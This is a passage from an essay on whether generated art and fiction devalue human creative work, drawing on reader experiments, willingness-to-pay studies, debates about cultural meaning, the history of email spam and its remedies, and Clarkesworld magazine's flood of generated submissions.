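Other researchers have tested the effect of authorship directly by giving readers the same text and changing only who they say wrote it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments, with 27,491 participants, for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They usually told some readers that an AI model had written a poem or story, and others that a participant in an earlier study had. Readers who believed AI was involved gave lower ratings, by an average of 6.2 percent according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity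 but Trails Top Humans*.

Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the researchers "really tried at different points to 'break'" this penalty. They varied the format and emotional tone, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They had people read articles about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and they gave the AI a name and a gender. A few of these changes seemed to matter in one experiment, but none did so consistently.

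The last experiment is the most worrying for human authors. It used five prize-winning stories by people and had 1,572 participants. Some were correctly told that a person had written the story, while others were told that AI had written it or that a person had written it with AI. Both false labels lowered the ratings by almost the same amount (0.393 and 0.390 on the researchers' scale). Novelists in the Cambridge survey feared that suspicion of AI use would damage their reputations, and this result supports that fear. It also shows a drawback of taking Zou's advice to adopt the tools, at least for authors who are open about using them.

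Once the researchers accounted for how authentic readers found a story, the label no longer lowered its rating. That doesn't prove that a lack of authenticity caused the lower ratings, because readers who dislike a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic. In some experiments, the effort readers thought the author had put in explained the lower ratings equally well.

An experiment with only two labels also can't show whether readers are marking AI work down or human work up. The difference matters to our novelist, because if readers mark human work up, she would gain from proving that she wrote her books. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague at MIT Sloan concluded that people favour content they know to be human but aren't averse to AI content.

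People's opinions of AI are also a poor guide to what they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people made 542,208 guesses about whether pictures were human or generated. The test included 24 human works, some dating back to the fifteenth century, and 26 generated ones. The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both generated, and even those with the lowest opinion of AI art chose generated favourites. According to the paper's subtitle, when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". Believing that a person made a picture may have helped them enjoy it, or they may have enjoyed it first and then assumed that only a person could have made it.

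### What people do with their money

Far more people say they would pay extra for human work than have been shown to do so. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, though they didn't have to pay anything.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested such claims with 654 Americans. Everyone read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the participants knew this, and the others believed Brown had written it. The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel and hears from a student who has used AI for an assignment. The researchers interrupted the story at the point where he starts to reply, and asked readers what they would give up to read the ending. They could offer part of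 a 50-cent bonus, or up to six minutes of typing. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read on, so it made sense to answer honestly.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with especially low marks for authenticity. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1 percent), the typing time they offered by 1.7 percent, and their reading time by about 2 percent. None of these three differences was statistically significant. Afterwards, 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, the label made no clear difference to what they offered.

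However, the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect we should expect. Overall, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings would reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents, from an average of about 18 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out only a drop in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which is probably about 2.5 cents, so they could have missed a drop of 1.3 cents. The result does make it unlikely that these readers would pay a premium of much more than 15 percent for a human author.

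In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked 864 readers whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The AI label made no significant difference to their answers. But in the experiment's simplest comparison, the label didn't significantly lower the story's ratings either, so the result is weak evidence about whether ratings and payments diverge.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest test with real money, three studies of computer games with 1,025 participants, including 180 people who worked in creative industries. Human designers told an AI coding agent how to improve a simple game, while an AI working without human guidance made other games. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Across the experiments, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for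 the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when they did. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann report no evidence that people intrinsically prefer human-made products. But their margin of error is roughly 6 cents, so buyers might still pay a premium of up to about a fifth of the price for human-made games. The "human" games were also a poor stand-in for human work, because an AI agent did the programming. Raj and colleagues found that readers penalize collaboration with AI as heavily as work by AI alone. If game buyers feel the same way, they had little reason to prefer either kind of game.

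Ratings and payments can also differ for good reasons. A rating costs nothing and expresses an opinion of the work, whereas an offer depends on what the buyer wants next. A reader may find a story inauthentic and still want to know how it ends. Abel and Johnson's participants had already read half the story, so their offers don't show whether a label would have stopped them from starting. They also chose in private, whereas people who buy a human-made print can hang it where guests will see it, and some may pay to show what they care about.

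Some audiences don't need a human at all. In *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) give the example of Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop star whose fans attend concerts and buy merchandise although they know she isn't real. They also note that people can like the design of a car or a pair of shoes without thinking about the designer's feelings. Human authorship probably matters more for a memoir or a love letter than for wallpaper, and romance novels may fall in between.

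### How many makers could a premium support?

Factories made furniture and cloth cheap, but some people still pay extra for a handmade table. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* predicts that human creative effort will become an artisanal good too. Abel and Johnson mention a similar possibility and compare it to the Arts and Crafts movement, which promoted handmade objects in response to mass production.

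A flood of generated work doesn't raise the price of human work by itself, since more substitutes usually push a price down. The price can rise only if buyers regard human work as a different product, can check that it is genuine, and want it enough to pay. Even then, the higher price may support fewer people. Suppose 1,000 novelists each earn $20,000 a year from readers who pay $3 a book. Generated novels then win over every reader who doesn't insist on a human author, while the rest buy as many books as before. The number of novelists who can still earn $20,000 is

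1,000 × share of readers who insist on human work × (new price ÷ $3)

| Readers who insist on human novels | Price they pay | Novelists supported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.00 | 100 |
| 10% | $9.00 | 300 |
| 37% | $3.45 | 426 |
| 33% | $9.00 | about 1,000 |

The third row uses a premium of 15 percent and the share of Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more. Assuming that everyone else stops buying human novels is pessimistic, since many readers would probably buy both kinds, but assuming that readers buy just as many books at the higher price is optimistic.

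Novels also differ from jumpers because any number of readers can buy the same e-book. If a knitter can make 25 jumpers a year, 1,000 customers who each want one a year need 40 knitters, but a few famous novelists could supply everyone who wants a human author. Painters who sell originals and musicians who play live are more like the knitter, because each can serve only so many people. A premium for human work might support a fair number of painters but only a few novelists.

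### Hoel's semantic apocalypse

A work might also lose meaning for people who know exactly who made it. In 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that could redraw a family photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind Hayao Miyazaki's films. Such pictures quickly filled social media. Two days after the release, the American writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel published *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. His argument runs roughly like this:

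1. If you repeat a word enough times, it loses its meaning for you and becomes mere sound. Psychologists call this semantic satiation.
2. Imitation is a form of repetition, and it is what generative AI does best.
3. The copies don't have to be perfect. They only have to be close enough.
4. When a culture produces enough near-copies of a work, people stop responding to what the original means and notice only its surface.
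5. AI can do this to any style, so all art is at risk.

The third premise addresses the common objection that AI art isn't as good as the real thing. Hoel compares a scene that took a Ghibli artist 15 months with a version he generated in 30 seconds, and he agrees that his version lacks the original's complexity and personality. He thinks such an imitation can still drain meaning from the original.

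The weakest step is the fourth, which takes an effect on one person repeating one word and applies it to a whole culture. Satiation with a word normally wears off soon after the repetition stops. It also comes from rapid repetition of the same word, whereas pictures on social media vary and appear between other things. And repetition often makes people fonder of something. In Hoel's own essay, his children choose Miyazaki's film My Neighbor Totoro every weekend, know its scenes by heart and jump up and down on the couch when the music starts. Hoel could reply that they are watching the original with full attention, while the copies offer only its surface, but that would make shallow imitation the problem rather than repetition.

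Hoel's evidence is mostly personal. He enjoyed his first generated picture, felt sad by the third, and expected to feel more distant from Totoro when he next watched it. He also cites other people who said the originals had lost some of their value. These reports deserve some weight, since meaning is something people experience. But they date from the first days of the craze for Ghibli-style pictures, when people might have been tired of the joke rather than of Studio Ghibli.

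A better test would run longer and include people who hadn't seen the copies. Over a month, researchers could show some participants hundreds of generated pictures in the Ghibli style and others the same number in unrelated styles. A week later, everyone would watch a Ghibli film they hadn't seen before and say how much it moved them, and the researchers could also record who stopped watching early. If Hoel is right, the people who had seen the Ghibli-style pictures should be less moved. A third group shown hand-drawn imitations would help show whether AI makes any difference beyond producing so many copies. No study seems to have done this.

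The closest evidence suggests that a flood of generated art could make human art more impressive by contrast. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants thought more highly of human creativity when they compared pictures labelled as human-made with pictures labelled as AI-made. But a brief comparison can't show the effects of months of exposure, and judging a picture creative isn't the same as finding it meaningful. The contrast also depends on labels, which most pictures people see online don't have.

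### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, answered Hoel in *The Colors of Her Coat*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He begins with ultramarine, the finest blue available to medieval European painters. The stone came thousands of miles from a mine in Afghanistan and was slow and difficult to turn into pigment. Painters saved it mainly for the Virgin Mary's coat, where a peasant might see a purer blue than any his lord could wear. In the nineteenth century chemists learned to make ultramarine artificially. By the 1960s the French artist Yves Klein could cover whole canvases in blue, and Alexander admits he would probably frown at one and walk past.

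Alexander gives other examples of wonders that became ordinary. Hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso once meant a long trip to Italy, but records let people hear him twenty times a day at home. Cameras could produce a hundred views of Paris in the time a painter needed for one. Alexander thinks he has lost something "deep and beautiful" because he can't marvel at Caruso as earlier audiences did, yet he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He also considers whether greater variety or new art forms make up for the loss, and finds neither answer fully convincing.

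Alexander's main reply is that individuals can resist the loss of meaning. He takes this idea from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who held that someone who really paid attention would find the thousandth sunset as beautiful as the first. If you can't enjoy Totoro after seeing too many imitations, Alexander says, "that's a skill issue". He accepts that this doesn't solve the problem for society, because some people won't have the skill, and he supports Hoel's search for a wider solution. He and Hoel disagree more about what a viewer can do about the loss than about whether it is real.

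Ultramarine is an imperfect parallel, because it lost its special meaning partly by becoming cheap, not only because people saw too much blue. When the pigment was rare and expensive, using it showed that someone had paid a great deal to honour the Virgin. Once it was cheap, using it no longer showed that. This is closer to Spence's failed signal than to a word that loses its meaning through repetition. Looking more closely may help people see the blue afresh, but it can't restore the meaning that depended on the expense.

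If art loses meaning because people know it is easy to make, then knowing that a scene takes 30 seconds to imitate might affect them even if they haven't seen many copies. Researchers could test this by telling only some participants how quickly the pictures can be made, and separately varying how many pictures each participant sees.

Caruso's records also differ from Ghibli-style pictures because they spread his own singing and made him rich. A generated family portrait spreads a look that Ghibli's artists developed, but it contains none of their drawings, and the person who makes it pays the AI company. Alexander's remedy wouldn't help the artists with this, and it might not help our novelist, because a reader who learns to see every book with fresh eyes may be delighted by generated romances too.

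### Benjamin and Greenberg

Critics worried about cheap copies long before AI. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Walter Benjamin argued that an artwork's aura comes partly from its history. A photograph of an altarpiece can show how it looks, but the photograph hasn't hung in the same church for 400 years. Benjamin thought that reproduction weakened this aura, but that it also freed art from its dependence on ritual and brought it to people who would never have seen the original.

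Benjamin's theory doesn't quite explain Hoel's sadness. As Benjamin noted, it makes little sense to ask which print of a photograph is the authentic one, and the same goes for a film. Audiences have only ever seen copies of Totoro, so it had no aura of this kind to lose. If Ghibli-style pictures take something away from the film, it is more likely the feeling that its style belongs to the particular people who spent years developing it.

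The American critic Clement Greenberg was concerned with imitation rather than exact copies. In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), he described kitsch as commercial culture that borrows the devices of serious art and turns them into formulas, so that audiences get the effects without having to work for them. This fits a good deal of generated fiction and pictures. In Greenberg's argument, audiences may get used to easier pleasures and stop looking for anything else, even if they haven't become numb to the originals, while the profits tempt serious artists to supply those pleasures. If he is right, the harm should appear as lost attention and sales, which are easier to measure than lost meaning.

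But Greenberg's examples included comics, Hollywood films and Tin Pan Alley songs, all of which have since produced work that critics admire. Cheap production also gave people a chance to learn. Scientific American points out that the studios that made B-movies in the 1960s and 1970s trained directors such as Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. Some people got better at directing by making bad films, but someone who generates 200 novels may learn more about marketing than about writing.

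### What photography and recording replaced

After photography became available to the public in 1839, it took away most of the trade in miniature portraits, which people had bought to remember what their relatives looked like. Some miniature painters became photographers or coloured photographs by hand. Painting survived, partly because it had always done more than record appearances. Alexander suggests that cameras drove artists towards Impressionism and Cubism, although both movements also had other causes. People still commission painted portraits, which may carry more prestige now that a photograph costs almost nothing, but few painters can make a living from them.

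Recorded music had a similar effect on performers. In 1906 the American bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that people would stop learning instruments if machines could play for them. When films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed the musicians who had accompanied silent films, even though audiences still loved music. Concerts survived, and recordings became a new source of income and fame for the most popular performers.

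In both cases, people still esteemed the art, but many who had ordinary jobs in it lost their livelihoods. This doesn't fit well with Hoel's prediction that the meaning of art itself drains away. Millions of people still visit the Louvre to see the Mona Lisa, one of the most reproduced pictures in the world, probably in large part because of the copies. But the crowds show only that people want to see the painting, not that it moves them as it might have moved someone who had never seen a copy.

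Generative AI may leave artists with fewer alternatives than photography did. Painters could turn to imagination and style because a camera couldn't invent a scene, but image generators imitate those too. Alexander himself asks why anything should stay scarce if AI surpasses all human artists. The presence of a particular person may stay scarce, and musicians can sell that at concerts even if generated songs sound just as good. Novelists have less to fall back on, since readings and signings are usually extras for people who already like their books.

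## How email spam works and what curbed it

Spamhaus, an organization whose blocklists help email providers reject unwanted mail, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. "Unsolicited" means that the recipient hasn't given permission, and "bulk" means that the sender has sent essentially the same message to many people. People who call generated novels spam usually mean that there are too many of them and that most are bad, but neither of these makes an email spam.

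For Spamhaus, the issue with spam is "consent, not content". Suppose our novelist writes a charming and truthful email about her new book. If she sends it to 1,000 readers who joined her mailing list, it is bulk mail that they asked for. If she writes to one literary agent she has never met, her email is unsolicited but normal. If she buys 100,000 addresses and emails all of them, it is spam, however well written it is.

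It makes sense to define spam without regard to quality, because recipients have to spend time looking at a message before they can judge it. If ten million businesses each sent everyone one excellent email a year, each of us would get about 27,000 a day. Senders are also poor judges of their own mail. According to Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), spammers were then promoting a definition of spam that amounted to "that which we do not send".

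Email providers can't easily check whether people agreed to receive a message. Many large ones therefore treat spam as "mail our users complain about", according to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. This means that quality matters to some extent, as well as permission. An unsolicited message that people like may get through, while a dull newsletter can end up in the spam folder even though its readers signed up for it.

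### One buyer in a million

Spam can pay even if almost everyone ignores it:

buyers needed per million messages = cost of sending a million messages ÷ profit per sale

In 2004 spammers charged advertisers about $50 per million messages (Laurie and Clayton, 2004, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*). An advertiser who makes a $50 profit on each sale would break even with one buyer in a million. But if the other 999,999 people each spend five seconds on the message, and their time is worth $25 an hour, together they lose almost $35,000. This loss is an externality because the spammer bears none of it.

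Researchers measured sales from spam by taking over part of Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and tracking about 345 million messages advertising drugs. Blocklists stopped three quarters of these, and the remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam*. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* reports that the orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. At one order for about every 12 million messages sent and a profit of $50 a sale, the campaign would make money only if a million messages cost less than about $4 to send, which is more plausible when the sender uses hijacked computers. The researchers estimated that they had seen only about 1.5 percent of the network, so the whole campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day.

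*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) has the best-known estimate of the total damage. It estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so society lost about $100 for every dollar they took in. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that this ratio was about three times the ratio for car theft.

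*The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes a list of the harms spam causes. People waste time on unwanted messages and miss important ones that land in the junk folder. Providers need more than five times as much server capacity as they would without spam, and firms pay for filtering.

The total depends heavily on a guess about how long users spend on each spam message. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, Joshua Gans, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, breaks the total into about $14 billion for users' time, at five seconds a message, and $6.5 billion for technology. Gans asked around and thought one second was more realistic, which would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. The ratio of harm to revenue would then be a little under 50 to 1, which is still high enough that the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

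### Filters and sender reputation

Filters have done the most to keep spam out of people's inboxes. When many users marked a message as spam, the software could look for the same words and links in other mail. Spammers responded with spellings such as "VIagrA" and with many different web addresses that led to the same shop. They also cast "not spam" votes themselves. In four months of data from Yahoo Mail in 2009, 63 percent of the "not spam" votes came from users who had never marked anything as spam, according to Conversable Economist.

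Providers also judge the sender. A computer or web domain gets a bad reputation if its mail draws complaints, goes to many addresses that don't exist, or suddenly increases in volume. Spammers can start again under a new identity, but providers put little trust in new senders. According to CircleID, a computer sending mail for the first time is more than 95 percent likely to be sending spam.

Spammers therefore tried to use other people's reputations. They sent mail from hijacked home computers and opened free accounts with respectable providers. In 2011 Yahoo was getting 2.5 million sign-ups a day and closed half the accounts within a week. Providers added puzzles with distorted letters to keep software from opening accounts, so spammers hired people to solve them. The advertised pay fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

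Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft have since set stricter rules for bulk senders, who must now prove that a message comes from the domain it names, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep complaints low. Validity's *2026 Email Deliverability Benchmark Report* (2026) advises senders to aim for fewer than one complaint per thousand messages. Validity, which sells services to bulk senders, also found that they sent less mail in 2025 than the year before, the first annual fall in the report's history. The company attributes the fall to the new rules and better targeting with AI.

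Filters now catch nearly all spam in tests. Răileanu and Luca (2026) report in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that one product caught 99.994 percent of spam without blocking any genuine mail. Makers can keep their results private, and half of the tested products are missing from the public report, so the published scores may overstate the industry's performance.

Much of the spam that is hardest to stop is fraud that looks like ordinary business mail. One message in the test was a German reminder about an unpaid invoice. It had no attachment and came through Amazon's email service. It also passed the domain check, which confirms which domain sent a message but not whether the domain's owner is honest. Its link led to a page that inspected the visitor's browser before revealing the real destination, which can fool automatic scanners.

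### Laws and banks

European Union law generally requires consent before a business sends marketing email to individuals. The American CAN-SPAM Act, in force since 2004, lets a business email people without their consent if it identifies itself honestly and stops when asked. Much legal American email is therefore spam by Spamhaus's definition. Both laws work best against companies with a known address and something to lose. They do less to deter people who run botnets, who already break more serious laws.

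Courts did more to curb spam by helping to shut down the equipment spammers used. Rustock, the largest botnet on record, had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. In March 2011 Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer and others got court orders in the United States and the Netherlands to seize the computers that controlled it. Spam worldwide fell by a third at about the same time.

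Spammers who sell goods also need a way to take payment. Rao and Reiley favoured pressuring the relatively few financial institutions that handled these sales. A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes, but finding another bank that will accept card payments for counterfeit pills takes much longer. When owners of drug and software brands began reporting such sellers to the card networks, banks closed many of their accounts, and some sellers struggled to stay in business. This remedy can't stop emails meant to steal bank passwords, because the thief doesn't need a merchant account.

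### Making senders pay

Charging for email could curb spam, which depends on sending being almost free. Postage of one cent per message would add $10,000 to the cost of sending a million messages, far more than most spam could earn. In theory, even a small charge would also reduce information congestion.

Postage on email is hard to collect because email has no built-in way to take payments. Rao and Reiley also doubted that postage paid to recipients would work. A criminal could hijack people's accounts, make them send thousands of messages to addresses he controlled, and keep the postage. Many people also dislike the idea of paying to write to a friend.

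A refundable deposit would cost honest senders less than postage. The sender would put down one cent per message, which the recipient could claim if the message was unwelcome. Validity puts the average complaint rate for bulk mail at 0.06 percent, so if only those who complain claimed the cent, an honest sender would lose $6 on a million messages. If one in ten recipients of spam claimed it, a spammer would lose $1,000 on the same number. But recipients could also claim the cent for mail they had asked for, and people whose computers were hijacked would lose the deposit on every message sent from them. Neither postage nor deposits became a general feature of email.

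Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed charging in computing time instead of money. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. Their scheme, later known as proof-of-work, goes roughly like this:

1. The sender's computer turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a mathematical puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which might take ten seconds, and sends the answer with the message.
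3. The recipient's computer checks the answer in a hundredth of a second and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

One proposed puzzle requires the sender to find a square root in arithmetic modulo a very large prime number. Finding the root takes many multiplications, but checking it takes only one. Because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million people. At ten seconds per puzzle, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. Recipients could exempt friends and mailing lists they had joined, and a central authority could approve other bulk mail for a fee.

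The puzzle takes the same amount of computing for honest senders and spammers, unlike the degrees in Spence's model, which are harder for less able workers to earn. It is supposed to deter only spammers because ten seconds of computing is worthwhile for a letter to a friend but not for one more spam message.

Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They calculated this in two ways, and compared each limit with the roughly 60 messages a day that an average computer sent, leaving out mailing lists:

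| Aim | Daily limit per computer | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Make most spam unprofitable | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Cut spam to 1% of genuine mail, if spammers control a million hijacked computers | 250 | 346 seconds |

The first limit is 33 times the average, but spammers would buy fast computers while other people would use what they had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap, a fast machine could be four times as quick as a slow one. People with slow machines would then be limited to about eight times the average under the first limit, and about four times under the second.

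Some honest people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton checked a British internet provider's records for about 50,000 customers on a typical weekday and found that 0.6 to 1.6 percent had sent more than the daily limits would allow. Many people also switch on their computers only when they want to send something, and hourly limits would have caught 5 to 13 percent. A price high enough to stop spammers would therefore stop many honest senders too.

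Hijacked computers are the deeper problem, because spammers can use them to solve the puzzles on other people's machines. Dwork later agreed that such computers made the idea unusable for email, according to CircleID. Other researchers suggested giving easier puzzles to senders with a good reputation. By then, large providers were filtering well enough without puzzles, according to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, and proof-of-work came to be used mainly in Bitcoin.

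### What filtering costs honest senders

Spam still made up 44.99 percent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Another company had put the share at 65 percent in June 2004. These are shares of all email sent, and filters remove most of the spam before anyone sees it.

Filters also remove mail that isn't spam. In 2025, 87.2 percent of the bulk mail that Validity tracked reached the inbox, 6.6 percent went to the spam folder and 6.1 percent never arrived. At that rate, the novelist's newsletter would miss the inboxes of about 127 of her 1,000 subscribers, all of whom had asked for it. The test of filters found almost no such mistakes, but it used a fixed set of messages, while Validity's data includes many kinds of bulk senders, some of whose mail people no longer want. So at most 12.7 percent of the mail in Validity's data was wrongly blocked, and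 that figure is a poor guide to personal email.

Filtering has also helped a few companies dominate email. A provider with a billion users sees a new spam campaign sooner than one with a thousand, gets more votes on it, and can spread the cost of its filter over more users. Gmail has 42.9 percent of mailboxes in Validity's figures, and Gmail, Yahoo, Microsoft and Apple together have over three quarters. Email hosting for organizations' own domains is less concentrated. In a scan of 3.08 million domains described in DMARCguard's *Email Provider Market Share 2026* (2026), Microsoft's business service handles 19.6 percent and Google's handles 13.6 percent.

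This gives the largest providers a power over senders that no law gave them. When they demand fewer complaints, everyone who sends a newsletter has to comply or lose most of their audience. Gans also points out that good filters attract users, so the large providers have gained something from spam. He describes the burden of fighting spam as a consequence of letting strangers write to each other, and wonders whether a closed circle of approved contacts would be better. Under that system, our novelist could no longer email an agent she has never met.

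### Did spam devalue genuine email?

Price is the easiest of the five senses of "devalue" to rule out, since most people never paid per message. Spam's effect on earnings is less clear. Honest businesses lose sales when filters block their mail, but Validity still describes email as the marketing channel with the best return. Customers also seem to have distinguished spam from promotions they had signed up for. In figures Laurie and Clayton collected in 2004, 0.7 to 1.6 percent of recipients responded to those promotions, compared with about 0.003 percent for spam.

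Spam took attention from genuine email. Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year, though they warned against taking this literally because people would give up on email first. Filters prevented most of this loss of attention, but they also cause some genuine messages to go unread.

Spam probably did little to reduce how much people value a message from someone they know. The sender's name still shows who wrote it, and getting many adverts doesn't make a friend's news less welcome.

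The information a message carries has suffered more. A company's name and logo used to be reasonable evidence that it had sent an email, but anyone can now copy both. In a survey of 6,000 shoppers, 43 percent said they had deleted or given up on at least one email in the past year because they doubted it was genuine, according to Gadgets Magazine's *43 PERCENT OF SHOPPERS DELETE EMAILS THEY DON'T TRUST, DIGICERT FINDS* (2026). Only 3 percent said they would click on an offer they couldn't verify. DigiCert, which ran the survey, sells the certificates that let companies show a verified logo, so it has an interest in the result. The survey doesn't show how many of the deleted emails were genuine, but shoppers who can't tell will delete some real ones. The companies they most often saw impersonated were delivery firms, whose messages people may be waiting for. This damage comes from impersonation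 rather than volume, so one convincing fake can do more of it than many obvious adverts.

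## Where the spam comparison holds and where it fails

People have compared generated content to spam for almost as long as ChatGPT has existed. In *A Concerning Trend*, Neil Clarke (2023) complained about "spam" submissions to Clarkesworld, the science fiction magazine he edits. He had first used the word for plagiarists, who wanted to be published without doing the work, and he saw chatbots as a new tool for the same kind of person.

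In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison argued that unwanted generated content needed its own name. He told The Guardian, in *Spam, junk … slop*, that before the word "spam" became common, not everyone realised that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. He hoped the word "slop" would show people who publish generated content without checking it that they are behaving badly too.

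### What counts as slop

Willison (2026) defines slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". "Unrequested" resembles Spamhaus's rule that spam is unsolicited. This criterion works better for messages than for goods in a shop, because nobody asked our novelist to write her book either. "Unreviewed" separates her from someone who publishes whatever a chatbot produces, but it also means that a carefully edited generated novel isn't slop, even if the editor hides how it was made. Willison doesn't always require content to be unreviewed. In April 2025 he learned that researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments, some with invented life stories, in a debating forum on Reddit. He called this "grade A slop", although the researchers had reviewed the comments first.

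Willison also quotes a Bluesky user's definition of slop as something that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". The user was annoyed with a co-worker who sent raw chatbot output for others to read. People have the same complaint about spam. But a reader who loves a novel doesn't regard the eight hours she spent on it as wasted, even if someone generated it in 45 minutes. The definition works best for people who have to read what they are sent, such as employees and editors.

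Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its 2025 word of the year, defines it by low quality and large quantity. Slop in that sense needn't resemble spam much, because Spamhaus defines spam without reference to quality.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025) object to treating slop as mere pollution. They ask why it keeps spreading if it has so little value, and answer that it supplies things people would enjoy but nobody made before because the audience was too small to cover the cost. Suppose 30 people would buy a romance about rival beekeepers in Wales, bringing in about $54. That is far too little to pay a novelist, but it just covers the $50 cost of generating the novel. Some pictures, such as one of yourself walking on the moon, have an even smaller audience. Kommers and colleagues add that people can use such content to express who they are, and that critics have often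 dismissed popular art that later critics admired.

Kommers and colleagues' point about unmet demand is convincing. On the stock-image marketplace, most sales of generated images didn't replace sales of human ones. But the spread of slop doesn't prove that the people who receive it want it. Email spam spread for years while almost everyone ignored it. Their own examples of how slop is used include employees churning out documents they don't believe in and dictators producing propaganda. This content is useful to the sender, but the people who have to read it may get nothing from it.

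### Comparing the features

Spam and generated works are both so cheap to produce that their makers can afford to have most of them fail, but they are not equally cheap. Generating a novel might cost $50, which in 2004 would have paid for a million spam emails. A generated song costs about two cents, which is closer to the cost of an email.

Spammers leave the work of sorting to other people, and so do many users of generative tools. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up* (2025) roughly calculates that if rejecting a manuscript without sending it to reviewers costs $20, five million junk manuscripts would cost academic journals $100 million. Their authors pay nothing to submit, so the journals would have to recover the money from subscribers or from the authors they publish. Sorting also takes up volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program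 curl, wrote in May 2025 that AI-written security reports amounted to an attack on the project. He said he would charge the senders for the wasted time if he could.

Books and email differ most on consent. People receive spam whether they want it or not, but a reader chooses to open a novel's page in a shop. Recommendations fall in between, because readers see titles they didn't ask for, but the shop chooses those titles and an author can't force it to include hers.

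The number of people who want the content varies widely. Almost nobody buys from spam, and most generated songs get hardly any plays, but some novels with substantial AI text have sold well enough to show that many readers want them.

Much spam is deceptive, though it doesn't have to be. When generated work deceives people, it is usually about who made it. In both cases, honest makers can suffer when people grow suspicious. But a human author can also lose a sale because the reader prefers a generated novel, while people rarely ignore genuine email because they prefer spam.

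### Clarkesworld's open door

Clarkesworld takes submissions from anyone. It turned 20 in October 2026 and had published 241 issues by then (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*). In 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, and 179 reached a second round of reading (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). In a 2023 note on Clarke's complaint, Willison pointed out that the magazine pays 12 cents a word. A 4,000-word story therefore earns its author $480.

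Clarke noticed that websites promoting "write for money" schemes favoured magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions. Many people seem to have pasted Clarkesworld's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). Clarke describes a typical example in RealClearBooks' *Drowning in Slop* (2024). The story is set in "2250-something", when the environment is collapsing and only three scientists can save the Earth. After a paragraph about each scientist, it skips to a celebration like the one at the end of Star Wars.

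Before October 2022, Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarized or generated stories. He banned 50 in December and almost 120 in January, according to Fast Company Middle East. The magazine normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, but in February it received more than 500 generated stories, according to Chicago Review of Books (2024). By the middle of the month, 38 percent of submissions had led to bans. On February 20, after more than 50 submissions came in before noon, Clarke closed the magazine to new stories. The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction did the same a few months later, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026).

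Clarke found the generated stories easy to reject, but there were too many of them. If rejecting one takes three minutes, rejecting 500 takes 25 hours. The effort of writing a story had once limited submissions, and the magazine had relied on that limit without having to enforce it.

It reopened in March 2023 with a system that works rather like a spam filter:

1. An automated check, which Clarke wrote himself, looks for signs of generated or plagiarized text. He keeps most of its rules secret and changes them as the patterns shift.
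2. Stories that pass go to the magazine's first readers as before.
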